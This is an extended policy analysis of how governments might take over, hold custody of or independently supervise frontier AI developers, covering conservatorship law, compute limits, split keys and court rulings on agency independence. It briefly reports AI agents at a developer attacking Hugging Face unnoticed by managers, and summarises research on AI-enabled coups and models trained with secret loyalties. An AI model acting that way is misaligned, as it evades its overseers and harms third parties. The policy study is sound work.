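A conservator could gain legal control of every copy of the weights on Friday evening without knowing where all of them were. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up a terabyte, which someone could copy in a little over two hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the developer had limited outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, the copy would take about nine days, and security staff would have a better chance of noticing.

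Taking over a frontier AI developer would not affect stolen copies of its model weights, and some may already exist. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing weights from American companies. Banks also have many copies of their records, but a thief who takes one can't use it to lend out the bank's deposits.

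The staff would be at least as hard to keep. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. Microsoft offered jobs to him and his colleagues, and by Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened to follow him there. Late on Tuesday, the board agreed to bring him back. The employees had money at stake in a planned share sale and a rich company ready to hire them, and they might react differently to a conservator who arrived after a scandal. But the episode shows that legal control of a frontier developer can be of little use without its engineers.

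The government could not make employees stay. The Thirteenth Amendment forbids involuntary servitude, and California, where most of the leading developers are based, generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. The conservator could pay people to remain and sue those who took trade secrets. That might keep the few dozen who knew how to operate and secure the existing models, at least for a few months, but developing the next model would require many more people.

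Much of the hardware a frontier AI company uses belongs to others. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80 per cent of it non-cancellable, according to *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams. The non-cancellable part is about $414 billion, or nearly $3.5 billion a month if paid evenly. A conservator would need enough revenue, or a public fund like the FDIC's, to pay these bills. It could instead repudiate the contracts, as a bank's receiver can, but the losses would then fall on cloud companies that have borrowed heavily to build data centres.

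### The Defense Production Act

No American law gives a regulator the power in the example, but the government has come close to using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, against a developer. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon ruled out using Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". According to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), on 24 February he gave Anthropic until that Friday to drop the restrictions and threatened to invoke the Act.

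*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) examines the powers the government might have used under Title I of the Act. The best established one lets it go ahead of other customers for a product that a company already sells. Title I also lets the president require companies to accept contracts and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defence, but the government has barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

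Whether the Act covered Hegseth's demand depended partly on whether Claude without contractual limits was the same product on new terms or a product Anthropic had never offered. Rozenshtein thinks the Act's broad wording on allocation arguably favours the government. An order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would be harder to defend, because the retrained model would look much more like a new product. Such an order might also violate the First Amendment if courts treated training choices as expression.

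Even on the broadest reading, Title I of the Defense Production Act is mainly a way to obtain goods and services. It might help a conservator get computing time from a cloud company, but it doesn't let the government dismiss managers or run a company for the public's safety. The Biden administration used another part of the Act, Title VII, in a since-rescinded executive order that made developers report on their training runs and safety tests.

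Lawfare reported that by that Friday the administration had apparently dropped the threat and turned to a supply-chain risk designation and a government-wide ban. Anthropic has challenged these measures in court with mixed results. A California court ruled in August that one designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld another designation, made under a different law, by 2–1, and Anthropic is challenging that ruling. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the court treated the department's failure to follow required advance procedures as harmless error. Congress might therefore need to state that a takeover is void if officials skip the steps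 meant to protect the company.

The Act's main powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft for a stopgap funding law, moved the date to 11 December. President Trump signed the funding law on 2 September, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). He has invoked the Act to expand petroleum production and refining, according to Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026).

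A House bill would renew the Act for five years and allow the use of Title I only after a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) reports that a committee approved the bill 41–0 in April. This limit might restrain a president less than it seems to, because presidents declare national emergencies themselves.

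### Seizure, compensation and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills hours before a national strike was due to begin. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running them for the government. In Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that neither the Constitution nor any law gave Truman this power. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress, which in 1947 had rejected a general power to seize factories in labour disputes.

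At the time, the Defense Production Act had a requisition title, but Truman's lawyers called its procedure too cumbersome for the crisis. Congress let that title lapse on 30 June 1953, according to congressional testimony by Levin (2025). A president who seized a developer today without a new law would have at least as much trouble in court as Truman did.

The Selective Service Act of 1948, still in the U.S. Code, lets the president take over a plant that refuses a compulsory order for goods that Congress has authorised for the exclusive use of the armed forces or the nuclear weapons programme. Courts might not accept that a company's data centres and models are a plant making "articles or materials". Even if they did, the law would help a president who wanted AI for the military but not one trying to make a developer safer.

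The government would also have to pay. The Army took over a laundry in Omaha during the Second World War, and the Supreme Court held in Kimball Laundry v. United States (1949) that the owner could claim compensation for the loss of its customers as well as for the use of its building and machines. That would matter for an AI developer because much of its value lies in its customers and staff.

Bank shareholders rarely get compensation, since their shares are usually close to worthless by the time the FDIC takes over. In California Housing Securities v. United States (1992), a federal appeals court rejected a takings claim by the owner of a savings institution, partly because the institution had accepted close regulation that included a possible takeover. Congress could try to put AI developers in the same position by making a takeover power a condition of their licences. But a solvent developer's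 shares would still be valuable. The *Common Dreams* piece cites a New York Times report that Anthropic plans to sell shares to the public at a valuation near $2 trillion. If a takeover cut that by a quarter, shareholders might claim $500 billion, and the government would have to argue that the danger had already destroyed the value before the conservator took over.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories. One of the programme's tasks would be to develop "proposed options" for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". Congress would have to pass another law to adopt any of them. The bill itself would not let the government take over anything, though news reports can make it sound like a nationalisation law.

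The bill's information requirements are stronger. A developer would have to provide its code, training data and weights on request, and could not release a model unless it complied. Violations would cost at least $1 million a day. Officials might therefore obtain a complete copy of a model without taking over the company, although the bill has no detailed rules for protecting the copy. The bill will lapse in early January if the current Congress does not pass it.

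The other frontier AI bills that Crowell & Moring described in November would let officials halt or restrict models, but not replace a developer's managers. President Trump has promised never to stifle AI, and Wiblin points out that overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

### Who appoints the conservator, and for how long

Hegseth's demand in February also shows how a government could misuse a takeover power. Anthropic could refuse because its managers still ran the company. A conservator who answered to the president could have accepted the Pentagon's terms immediately, and nobody at the company would have had the authority to stop it. The Supreme Court's decision on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac suggests that judges would give a conservator a lot of freedom if Congress copied the wording of the housing law.

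R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management in the name of safety or security. That history does not settle whether frontier AI is different, but it is a reason to make any takeover power hard to use.

Congress could stop one official from both declaring an emergency and taking charge of the company. The regulator might have to convince a second agency that the trigger had occurred, and then a judge in a sealed hearing within 24 hours, as for large financial companies under Dodd-Frank. The judge should be able to examine the evidence that the trigger occurred. Having the company at the hearing would be fairer, but it would give managers time to move the model weights.

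Another safeguard would be to choose possible conservators before anyone knew which company they might run. *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms* (Avi-Yonah, 2026) describes a similar method for the bipartisan commission that would manage Sanders's proposed public AI fund. The president would nominate its seven members from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. A panel chosen this way could supply a conservator within hours, but a president who could dismiss its members at will would still have strong influence over them.

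The law could also forbid a conservator from removing a model's safeguards, offering government agencies new uses for it, or moving copies of its weights elsewhere. Courts would need to be able to enforce these limits, whereas they cannot enforce most limits on the FDIC when it runs a failed bank. The government may sometimes have a good reason to break one of these limits, such as a foreign attack, but it could then ask Congress to allow it.

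Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac show the danger of a conservatorship with no deadline. A conservatorship of an AI company might last 90 days, and a judge could extend it once for another 90. The company would then return to its shareholders under new managers unless Congress voted otherwise. Six months may be too short to repair a badly run company, since Wells Fargo needed more than seven years to satisfy the Fed. The conservator could deal with the immediate danger and leave the slower repairs to a supervisor that can issue binding orders.

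### Monitors, special shares and resolution plans

A court-appointed monitor would be much less drastic. In 2013, after Apple lost a case about fixing e-book prices, a federal judge appointed the lawyer Michael Bromwich to check its compliance for two years. Apple objected to his bill of more than $138,000 for the first two weeks and to his requests to interview senior executives, but an appeals court let him continue. A monitor at an AI developer could have full access to the company's tests and logs, at the company's expense, and report to a judge. The monitor could not stop a training run, so the judge would have to be ready to act quickly on the reports.

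A golden share lets a government veto particular decisions without owning much of the company. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the U.S. government received one that covers decisions such as closing mills or moving jobs abroad. That September, U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at its mill in Granite City, Illinois, after the administration objected. A golden share in an AI company could cover moving model weights overseas, releasing a model that had failed a required test, or selling the company.

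Trump has said he "might" take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic like the government's holding in Intel, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. A special share with veto rights could give the government more control than a much larger holding of that kind, but the government can veto only decisions it hears about, and managers could hide a training run. The rights can also be assigned to a particular person, as in U.S. Steel's charter, which gives most of them to Trump by name while he is president and to government departments afterwards.

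Compulsory resolution plans would do the most to prepare for a takeover, and Congress could require them without creating a takeover power. A developer's plan would list every authorised copy of its weights, everyone who held a key and the staff needed to run the models safely. Cloud contracts would have to continue under a conservator, as many of the largest banks' financial contracts now do for a short period after a failure. Key engineers could agree in advance to stay for 90 days for a bonus, and the company could set aside enough money to pay for computing for that period. The plan would also be useful in an ordinary bankruptcy, because the court would know what had to stay secure until the company was sold.

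Bank resolution plans have often worked less well in a crisis than they appeared to on paper, so a supervisor would have to test an AI developer's plan. The developer could give a team of outsiders control of an isolated copy of one of its models, along with the written instructions. The team would have from Saturday morning until Sunday night to run, restrict and shut down the model without help from the people who built it.

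## What public custody would solve and what new dangers it would bring

A conservator who took over an AI developer would spend the first weekend looking for copies of the weights, persuading engineers to stay and arranging to pay for rented machines. A public body that already held the weights or the compute could have dealt with much of this in advance. Whether custody is worthwhile depends largely on how much less the government would have to rely on companies to act and to provide information and expertise.

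Custody would let a public body act without the developer's cooperation if it held the only usable copy of a model, or hardware that the developer could not replace. Control of hardware works best before the model exists, because a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run (Barnett 2026, *The Closing Window*). Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt AI development. A public owner of the large clusters could stop a training run, but not a finished model that the developer had already copied. If the weights had never left public machines, officials could have withdrawn Fable 5 in June without writing to Anthropic, and could have blocked only the customers they were worried about.

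Public custody would make the overseer less dependent on developers for information. The operator of a data centre can see how many chips a customer is using, for how long, and how much data is leaving the building, so a developer could not hide a large training run from it. If officials also held the weights, they could test a model whenever they liked. But OpenAI had the weights, the machines and the logs in July, and its staff still did not know that their agents were attacking Hugging Face. A public custodian would have the same access and could make the same mistake, and there might be nobody outside to notice.

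Public custody would do little to fix the government's lack of expertise. The federal government owned the Los Alamos laboratory, where scientists designed the first atomic bombs, but the University of California ran it from 1943. Unlike a frontier developer running a public data centre, the university had no competing product to sell. A non-profit operator would be closer to the Los Alamos model, but it would have to hire from the few companies that build frontier AI.

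### The size of the bill

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to make capital investments of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to Charles Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Public programmes are far smaller, even though some of that money has nothing to do with AI and much of the rest pays for serving customers, not for training models.

The US National AI Research Resource gives academics access to computing and data. It began as a pilot in January 2024, partly with capacity donated by companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. The task force that designed it asked for $2.6 billion over six years. The four big companies now spend that much in about 32 hours. California's frontier AI law provides for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, but so far it only requires a consortium to plan the cluster and report by 1 January 2027, if the legislature funds the work.

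Europe has built more public computing capacity. EuroHPC, a partnership between the EU and national governments, helped pay for Jupiter, a German supercomputer with about 24,000 AI chips. Britain's Isambard-AI has 5,448 chips of the same type. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing power equivalent to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI. The European and British chips are roughly as fast as an H100, so Colossus 2 has about 60 times the computing power of Jupiter and 275 times that of Isambard-AI. The EU also plans "gigafactories" of about 100,000 chips each, but one would still have only a fraction of Colossus 2's capacity.

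A rich government could afford a cluster this large. Renting the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s for a year at $2 per chip per hour would cost about $26 billion, roughly three times the annual budget of the National Science Foundation, which runs the American programme. But the cluster would not give the government a monopoly, and private ones would soon be larger. Epoch AI expects a Meta data centre to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion on its Colossus data centres in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays a Financial Times report.

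Buying the developers would cost even more. At Anthropic's reported target valuation of nearly $2 trillion, half the company would cost about $1 trillion, roughly what the United States spends on its military in a year. Shared keys or metered chips would be far cheaper, because the companies would keep paying for the machines.

### How a compute limit leaks

Published proposals for a strict limit on training runs range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). Even if a public body controlled every large cluster and enforced the 10^27 limit, a run of the same size would produce a more capable model each year, because developers would keep finding better algorithms and data.

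If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, a run at the limit is worth g^t times as much after t years. Its worth doubles in ln 2 / ln g years, which is about 7.6 months at g = 3 and about 4.6 months at g = 6.

Nobody knows g with any precision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that put it between 2 and 6. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined the results of many tests into one capability score. It used Meta's Llama models, which come in several sizes trained in the same way, to estimate how much extra compute improves capability, and attributed the remaining progress to better methods. Its central estimate was 6, but the estimates ranged from 1 to 50 depending on which Llama models it used.

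Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* found that published error bars for algorithmic progress ranged from 1.1 to 300. Its author's best guess is 10, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50, though he jokes that his guess might change from day to day. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reaches its much higher figure by tracking the cheapest model to reach each level of capability.

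The strongest evidence for a low estimate of algorithmic progress comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). An earlier study had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with individual improvements removed, added estimates from other research, and could explain a gain of less than 100 times at small scale, or at most about 1.5 times a year. Most of the rest seems to come from a few changes that help more in larger training runs, above all the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

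The table shows what each figure would mean for a fixed limit. The last column uses an estimate from the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that 16 H100 chips can perform 10^22 operations in about a week.

| Efficiency gain per year | Basis | Time until a run at the limit is worth twice as much | Time until 16 chips could match a 10^27 run in a week |
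|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | Upper bound at small scale, from Gundlach and colleagues | 20 months | 28 years |
| 3× | A common estimate | 7.6 months | 10.5 years |
| 6× | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 4.6 months | 6.4 years |
| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess | 3.6 months | 5 years |
| 60× | MIRI's high estimate | 2 months | 2.8 years |

The slowest rate is probably too optimistic for a real limit, because it comes from experiments on very small models and leaves out most progress in the later stages of training. A limit near today's frontier would also leave developers enough compute to benefit from the improvements that work best at large scale. The fastest rate may be too pessimistic, because cheap models often learn from the outputs of expensive ones, and a limit that applied to everyone would stop developers from building more expensive ones.

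A limit might also slow the search for better algorithms, but perhaps not by much. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations behind two leading open models and found that about half had needed no more computing power than that of eight H100s. The transformer's inventors tested it on a single machine with eight older chips. Barnett counted only published experiments, not failed ones, and gave every innovation equal weight, so he may have underestimated how much a limit would hinder research.

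A limit on training compute would slow progress considerably, even if efficiency kept improving. The compute used to train frontier models has been growing about fivefold a year. If efficiency also grows sixfold a year, the effective size of training runs grows 30-fold a year without a limit and sixfold if the limit holds compute constant. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that capability would have risen at a little over half its recent pace if training compute had stayed the same.

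The authority could keep the effective limit constant by dividing the stated limit by g every year. At g = 6, a limit of 10^27 operations would have to fall to about 4.6 × 10^24 after three years. That is not far above the 3 × 10^24 operations that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V3, a model it released openly in 2024.

A central bank's policy rate, like a compute limit, can lose force over time. If inflation rises from 3 to 5 per cent while the rate stays at 4, borrowing becomes cheaper in real terms. But the Fed sees new price data every month and can move its rate in either direction. A compute authority that owned the clusters could change its limit just as quickly, but it would have no monthly index of algorithmic efficiency to guide the change. Its limit would also tend to fall over the long run, because more efficient algorithms remain available once discovered.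 Each cut would subject smaller clusters to the authority's control, until it was policing universities and ordinary businesses.

Barnett therefore thinks governments would also have to restrict research into more capable AI to make a pause last more than a few months. The draft treaty sets a limit of 10^24 operations, bans such research, and creates a body that can adjust the limit. Officials would have to track researchers and interview them about their work, which would be far more intrusive than inspecting a company's records.

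### Models that custody would not reach

Custody in one country would not cover foreign developers or published weights. Barnett argues that because weights are so easy to copy, even a government that had deleted a dangerous model might be unable to prove it to a rival. Old capabilities also get cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance on standard tests had been falling by a factor of five to ten a year.

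New chips are easier to control than models. The United States and its allies could track each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. Finding chips already sold or smuggled would be much harder, as would getting another government to open a military data centre to inspectors. Without an agreement that rivals accepted and could verify compliance with, custody would slow the custodian's own developers most.

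### Power in fewer hands

The main objection to custody is that it could help someone seize power. Coups have always needed many people to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take over the government, but officers of elite units refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, published in April 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this protection by doing the work of soldiers, officials and engineers. They describe three ways this could happen. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to them. Someone who controls training could give a model a secret loyalty that remains when other people use it. Or a small group could have exclusive access to capabilities such as weapons design, hacking and strategic planning.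 The group might then take over the armed forces, build its own military power, or dismantle checks on its authority while appearing to act legally.

Poorly designed public custody would make it easier to misuse frontier AI. A single public project could keep its best models to itself, would probably have few outsiders qualified to check them for hidden loyalties, and might answer to one head of government. Private developers pose similar risks, since their chief executives already control the training of powerful models. Custody would protect the public from misuse by a company executive but increase the danger of misuse by a president.

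No one has yet carried out a coup with AI, and the argument depends on systems more capable and reliable than today's. The July attack gives it some support, since about 700 agents worked together without the company's managers knowing. The argument is also hard to test safely, and evidence for it might come too late to act on.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) applies similar reasoning to a merged national or allied project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Hadshar is a researcher at Forethought, so the paper isn't independent support for the coup argument. The research group tentatively concluded that merging was probably a bad idea because it would concentrate power. It was so unsure that it advised readers against being very confident in the benefits of merging.

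A single project would end the race among Western companies, but Forethought thought regulation could moderate that race without a merger. China might respond to a merger by speeding up. Security might improve because there would be fewer systems to protect, but the project would also attract more determined thieves. The project could have internal checks and let many companies sell services based on its models, but its managers could later abandon those policies, whereas a company has to compete to survive. Forethought's later note *AGI and World Government* raised the possibility that the first project to build AGI could become something like a world government if AI then improved very quickly.

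The case against merging developers into a single project is weaker than it was in 2024, because it assumed governments could regulate several developers reasonably well. By December 2026 the United States had a voluntary accord and no federal law. Even *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided argument against a single project, concedes that separate developers may find it harder to agree on high safety standards. If supervision kept failing, concentrating power in one project might become less dangerous than leaving several developers poorly supervised.

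### Ways to divide custody

One reply to the coup argument is to split the keys. A cryptographic method from 1979 can divide a key into five pieces so that any three rebuild it and any two reveal nothing. Suppose each key-holder independently has a one in ten chance of going along with an abuse of power. The chance that at least three would do so is less than 1 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single custodian. But if all five took orders from the same president, the chance could be close to 10 per cent again. The holders would need to owe their jobs to different parties, such as Congress, the courts, the president, the developer and perhaps an allied government.

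Split keys control whether a model starts, but not what an authorised user does with it afterwards. Someone permitted to run a model for cyber defence could use it to attack. The key-holders would therefore also need logs of how officials and companies use the model, kept where those users cannot reach them.

Countries could also share custody. Forethought has discussed Intelsat, the organisation governments set up in 1964 to run communications satellites, as a model for treating AGI as shared commercial infrastructure. Members invested in the network and voted roughly in proportion to how much they used it. The United States began with more than half the shares, but an agreement that took effect in 1973 limited any one member to 40 per cent of the votes on the board. An AI version could give allies access to the best models and a share of control in return for money.

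An American president might refuse to let foreign governments veto the use of American models, and the custodians might disagree in an emergency. Unlike the nuclear plan of 1946, shared custody would not need a rival's consent, since allied democracies could begin without China. But an arrangement without China would not stop a race with it.

A government could also separate those who hold models from those who use them. Under one design, a public project would carry out only the largest stage of training. The law would forbid it to sell services, lobby or use the models itself, and private companies would compete to adapt them for customers. No company could monopolise the most capable models, and the project would have little commercial reason to hurry. But if the companies received copies of the weights, the government would again depend on them to switch the models off. To prevent this,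 the companies would have to work on public machines without taking copies of the weights.

The legal separation would also have to hold under pressure. In the first years after the Second World War, the civilian Atomic Energy Commission kept America's nuclear weapons and the armed forces would have used them in a war, but the president commanded both. A rule against using the models would offer little protection if the same official could order the custodian to hand them over and someone else to run them. Davidson and his co-authors recommend precautions that do not depend on custody, such as training models to refuse to help with a coup, having outsiders audit them for secret loyalties, and buying military AI from several developers.

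### Stopping a model without being able to use it

The designs least vulnerable to the coup argument let officials stop a model but not run it. A shared key or an expiring chip licence is of little direct use to someone who wants AI to command troops or hack an election. A president could still abuse the power to stop models by shutting down a disfavoured company, or every model except a friendly company's. Splitting the key among independent holders would make this harder, as would requiring every large developer to renew its licence on the same terms. The main doubt is still whether the hardware could resist tampering by its owner.

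Public allocation of compute could work as a temporary brake. A six-month freeze would limit growth in training while examiners investigated a danger, and the authority could then lift it. But a permanent limit would become either weaker or more intrusive over time.

A single project or full nationalisation is harder to defend. Either would give officials the most control and the most power to abuse, and could cost trillions of dollars. The best case for them would be a model too dangerous for any company to hold safely. Even then, independent key-holders, outside auditors and a ban on the custodian using the model should be in place before the weights arrive, because a custodian who already controls the model may be strong enough to refuse them. An escrowed copy is usually not worth the risk, because it creates another target for thieves and gives officials a model they might run in secret,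 while the original keeps running.

Existing public computers are too small to give governments control over frontier training, but examiners could use them to test models. Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips could run many copies of a frontier model. A supervisor with a secure share of such a machine would not need a developer's chips, though it would still need the developer's weights and would have to protect them.

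## Whether a supervisor can have a central bank's independence

Split keys protect the public only if the people who hold them don't all answer to the same president. Lumiere's commission, with its fourteen-year terms, has the same requirement, which American law now makes hard to meet. Since June 2026 the president has been able to fire the leaders of most federal agencies for any reason, with the Federal Reserve as the main exception.

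Because the Fed is both a central bank and a bank supervisor, the exception could rest on either role. If it protects the Fed as an institution, Congress might build an independent AI overseer on similar lines, but an exception only for the Fed's control of money would offer little basis for one. The White House and the Supreme Court have given different answers.

### Dividing the Fed by function

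The Fed's supervisory side looked vulnerable even before President Trump returned to office. In January 2025 Michael Barr announced that he would step down as vice chair for supervision to avoid a dispute over whether the president could remove him from that post, though he stayed on the Board. The law says that a president may remove a governor only "for cause", but it does not explicitly extend that limit to the post of vice chair.

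On 18 February 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14215. It required independent agencies to submit their significant rules to the White House for review and bound their staff to the president's and attorney general's interpretations of the law. The White House budget office would set performance standards for agency heads. The order exempted the Fed's monetary policy but covered its supervision and regulation of banks.

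Katz and Miran had proposed a similar division in 2024. They wanted to move bank supervision into new sections of the Fed under presidential appointees, because supervisors make political choices, such as which mergers to allow or how much risk to assign to a city's bonds. Miran later became Trump's chief economic adviser and then a Fed governor.

In May 2025, the Supreme Court let Trump keep two fired officials out of office while they sued, one from the National Labor Relations Board and one from a board that hears civil servants' appeals, according to The Washington Times (2025). The officials had warned that a ruling against them would endanger the Fed too. In its unsigned order in Trump v. Wilcox, the majority replied that the Fed was a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity" in the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, as the Washington Examiner's *Supreme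 Court allows Trump to fire independent agency heads* reported. The majority described the Fed as a whole in a single sentence, which did not settle which of its features set it apart.

### The rulings of 29 June 2026

In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Trump could fire Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), without citing inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct in office, the only grounds for removal Congress had allowed. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, who cannot answer to voters for officials he is unable to dismiss. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that most independent agencies relied on.

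Roberts identified three of the FTC's powers as executive: writing binding rules, investigating companies and deciding cases against them in-house, and suing for penalties in federal court. In *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, the Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to apply to other commissions with such powers. An AI supervisor would almost certainly be one of them, since it would need to order corrections and punish a developer that refused.

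The other case concerned Lisa Cook, a Fed governor. In August 2025 William Pulte, who heads the agency that runs Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, accused her of having claimed two homes as her main residence, before she joined the Board, to get cheaper mortgages. Trump fired her five days later. A district court ordered that she stay in office while her lawsuit proceeded, and in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) the Supreme Court refused, 5–4, to suspend that order.

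The majority held that courts can review whether a president has cause to remove a governor, and that they can keep the governor in office during the lawsuit. Cause must meet a "substantial threshold", which depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job. But the justices decided the case on procedure, finding that Trump should have explained the evidence to Cook and told her how and by when she could respond. They did not decide whether she had committed fraud or whether the accusation would justify firing her, and Trump may try again after giving proper notice.

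The government had not disputed that Congress could protect Fed governors, but Justice Clarence Thomas did in his dissent. The First and Second Banks of the United States were free of presidential control, and Roberts concluded from this history that monetary policy "should not be subject to political interference". Thomas objected that those banks had no governmental power, whereas the Fed's Board can fine a bank $1 million a day for breaking its reporting rules. Roberts replied by citing research that describes the early banks as watchdogs over state-chartered banks.

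The early banks did restrain the state banks, but mainly by collecting their notes and demanding gold or silver in exchange, as any other holder of the notes could. They had no power to give the state banks orders, so the history is a much better precedent for the Fed's interest rate than for its examiners.

Roberts allowed the examiners to keep their protection anyway. In a footnote, he upheld the Fed with its "existing enforcement authorities", but said the Court was not suggesting that Congress could add regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". The protection therefore covers the whole Fed as it stands, but its basis is monetary policy, so new duties may have to be closely tied to that function. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented, asked whether the existing supervisory powers have that connection or survive only because they are old. The law firm Jones Day (2026) lists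 how much executive power the Fed may hold among the questions still open.

The footnote also makes it risky to seek independence for AI supervision by placing it inside the Fed. The Fed can examine how banks use AI as part of bank supervision, but testing Anthropic's models for hacking skills has no obvious connection to interest rates. Data centre spending may affect inflation, but this would be a weak reason for the Fed to inspect a developer's safety tests.

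A president cannot fire a governor simply for being too strict with banks, but the justices did not rule on Executive Order 14215, in which the president still claims a right to review the rules the Fed writes for banks. Presidents can also change supervision through ordinary appointments, as when Bowman narrowed it in 2025 and 2026 without Trump having to fire anyone.

### Three arguments for an AI exception

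To get the Fed's protection, an AI commission would need at least two votes from the six justices who sided with Trump in Slaughter, even if all three dissenters supported it. Roberts and Brett Kavanaugh are the most likely, because they joined the majority in both cases. But both justified the Fed's exception by the history of central banking. Cleary Gottlieb's *Humphrey’s Executor Overturned* (2026) describes the Fed as "perhaps even a unique exception".

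One could argue for another exception where a body works through property it owns and seldom has to give orders, such as a public corporation that owned the largest data centres and leased time on them. Thomas quotes Alexander Hamilton's defence of the First Bank, that its rules would "only concern the disposition of its own property". A compute corporation that only managed its own machines would fit that description better than the modern Fed does. Roberts also accepted in Slaughter that not every body Congress creates has executive power, and gave Georgetown University as an example.

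But the president controls many things that the government owns. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the public electricity company that Lilienthal once ran, owned dams and power stations, yet President Franklin Roosevelt fired its chairman, Arthur Morgan, in 1938. A federal appeals court upheld the firing because the company's work was mainly executive. A court could apply the same reasoning to a public body that holds compute.

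A compute corporation would need a law against private frontier training, and if it enforced that law itself, it would be using executive power. Congress could leave enforcement to the Commerce Department, but then a president who disliked the corporation's decisions could tell Commerce to ignore private clusters, and the corporation would lose its control over developers. Custody would bring an AI body somewhat closer to the Fed's exception, but the body would still fall outside it.

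The second argument relies on a quasi-private structure. Commercial banks own the 12 regional Federal Reserve Banks, whose presidents help set interest rates, and Roberts treated this as evidence that Congress wanted to keep the Fed at a distance from politics. An AI overseer might look similar if frontier developers owned part of it and chose some of its directors, but it would then depend on the companies it was supposed to watch.

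Making a supervisor a private body does not guarantee its independence either. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Google named as one model for its FARO, is legally a private non-profit corporation, but in 2010 the Supreme Court struck down the rules that protected its members from removal. The Court's reasons were that the members exercised government power and that the officials who could dismiss them were also protected from removal by the president.

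Historical precedent persuaded the Court, but there is almost none for AI. The nearest is the Atomic Energy Commission of 1946, whose members a president could remove only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The commission had custody of a dangerous technology, as an AI custodian would. But dozens of agencies had similar protection, and Roberts refused in Slaughter to treat long practice as proof that Congress had the power to grant such protection.

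A Lawfare article describes the Fed's exception as resting on "shaky historical but strong prudential grounds". The prudential concern in Cook was largely about unsettling an institution on which the world economy already depends, and Kavanaugh warned that even temporary doubt about the Fed's status could cause turmoil. That concern does not apply to a commission that does not exist yet. If the article is right, an advocate could still make a different prudential argument, that political interference with AI safety would also be dangerous.

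### Sunstein's promise

Sunstein favours an independent AI commission but considers it "unlikely (but not impossible)" that Congress could create one. His commission would write rules, impose civil penalties and issue emergency orders, powers of the kind the Court classed as executive in Slaughter.

As a substitute, Sunstein suggests that the president might publicly agree to remove members only for cause. Nobody could enforce the agreement, but he thinks it could still be important. A president who broke it would have to explain why, and senators could remind him of it when he nominated a replacement.

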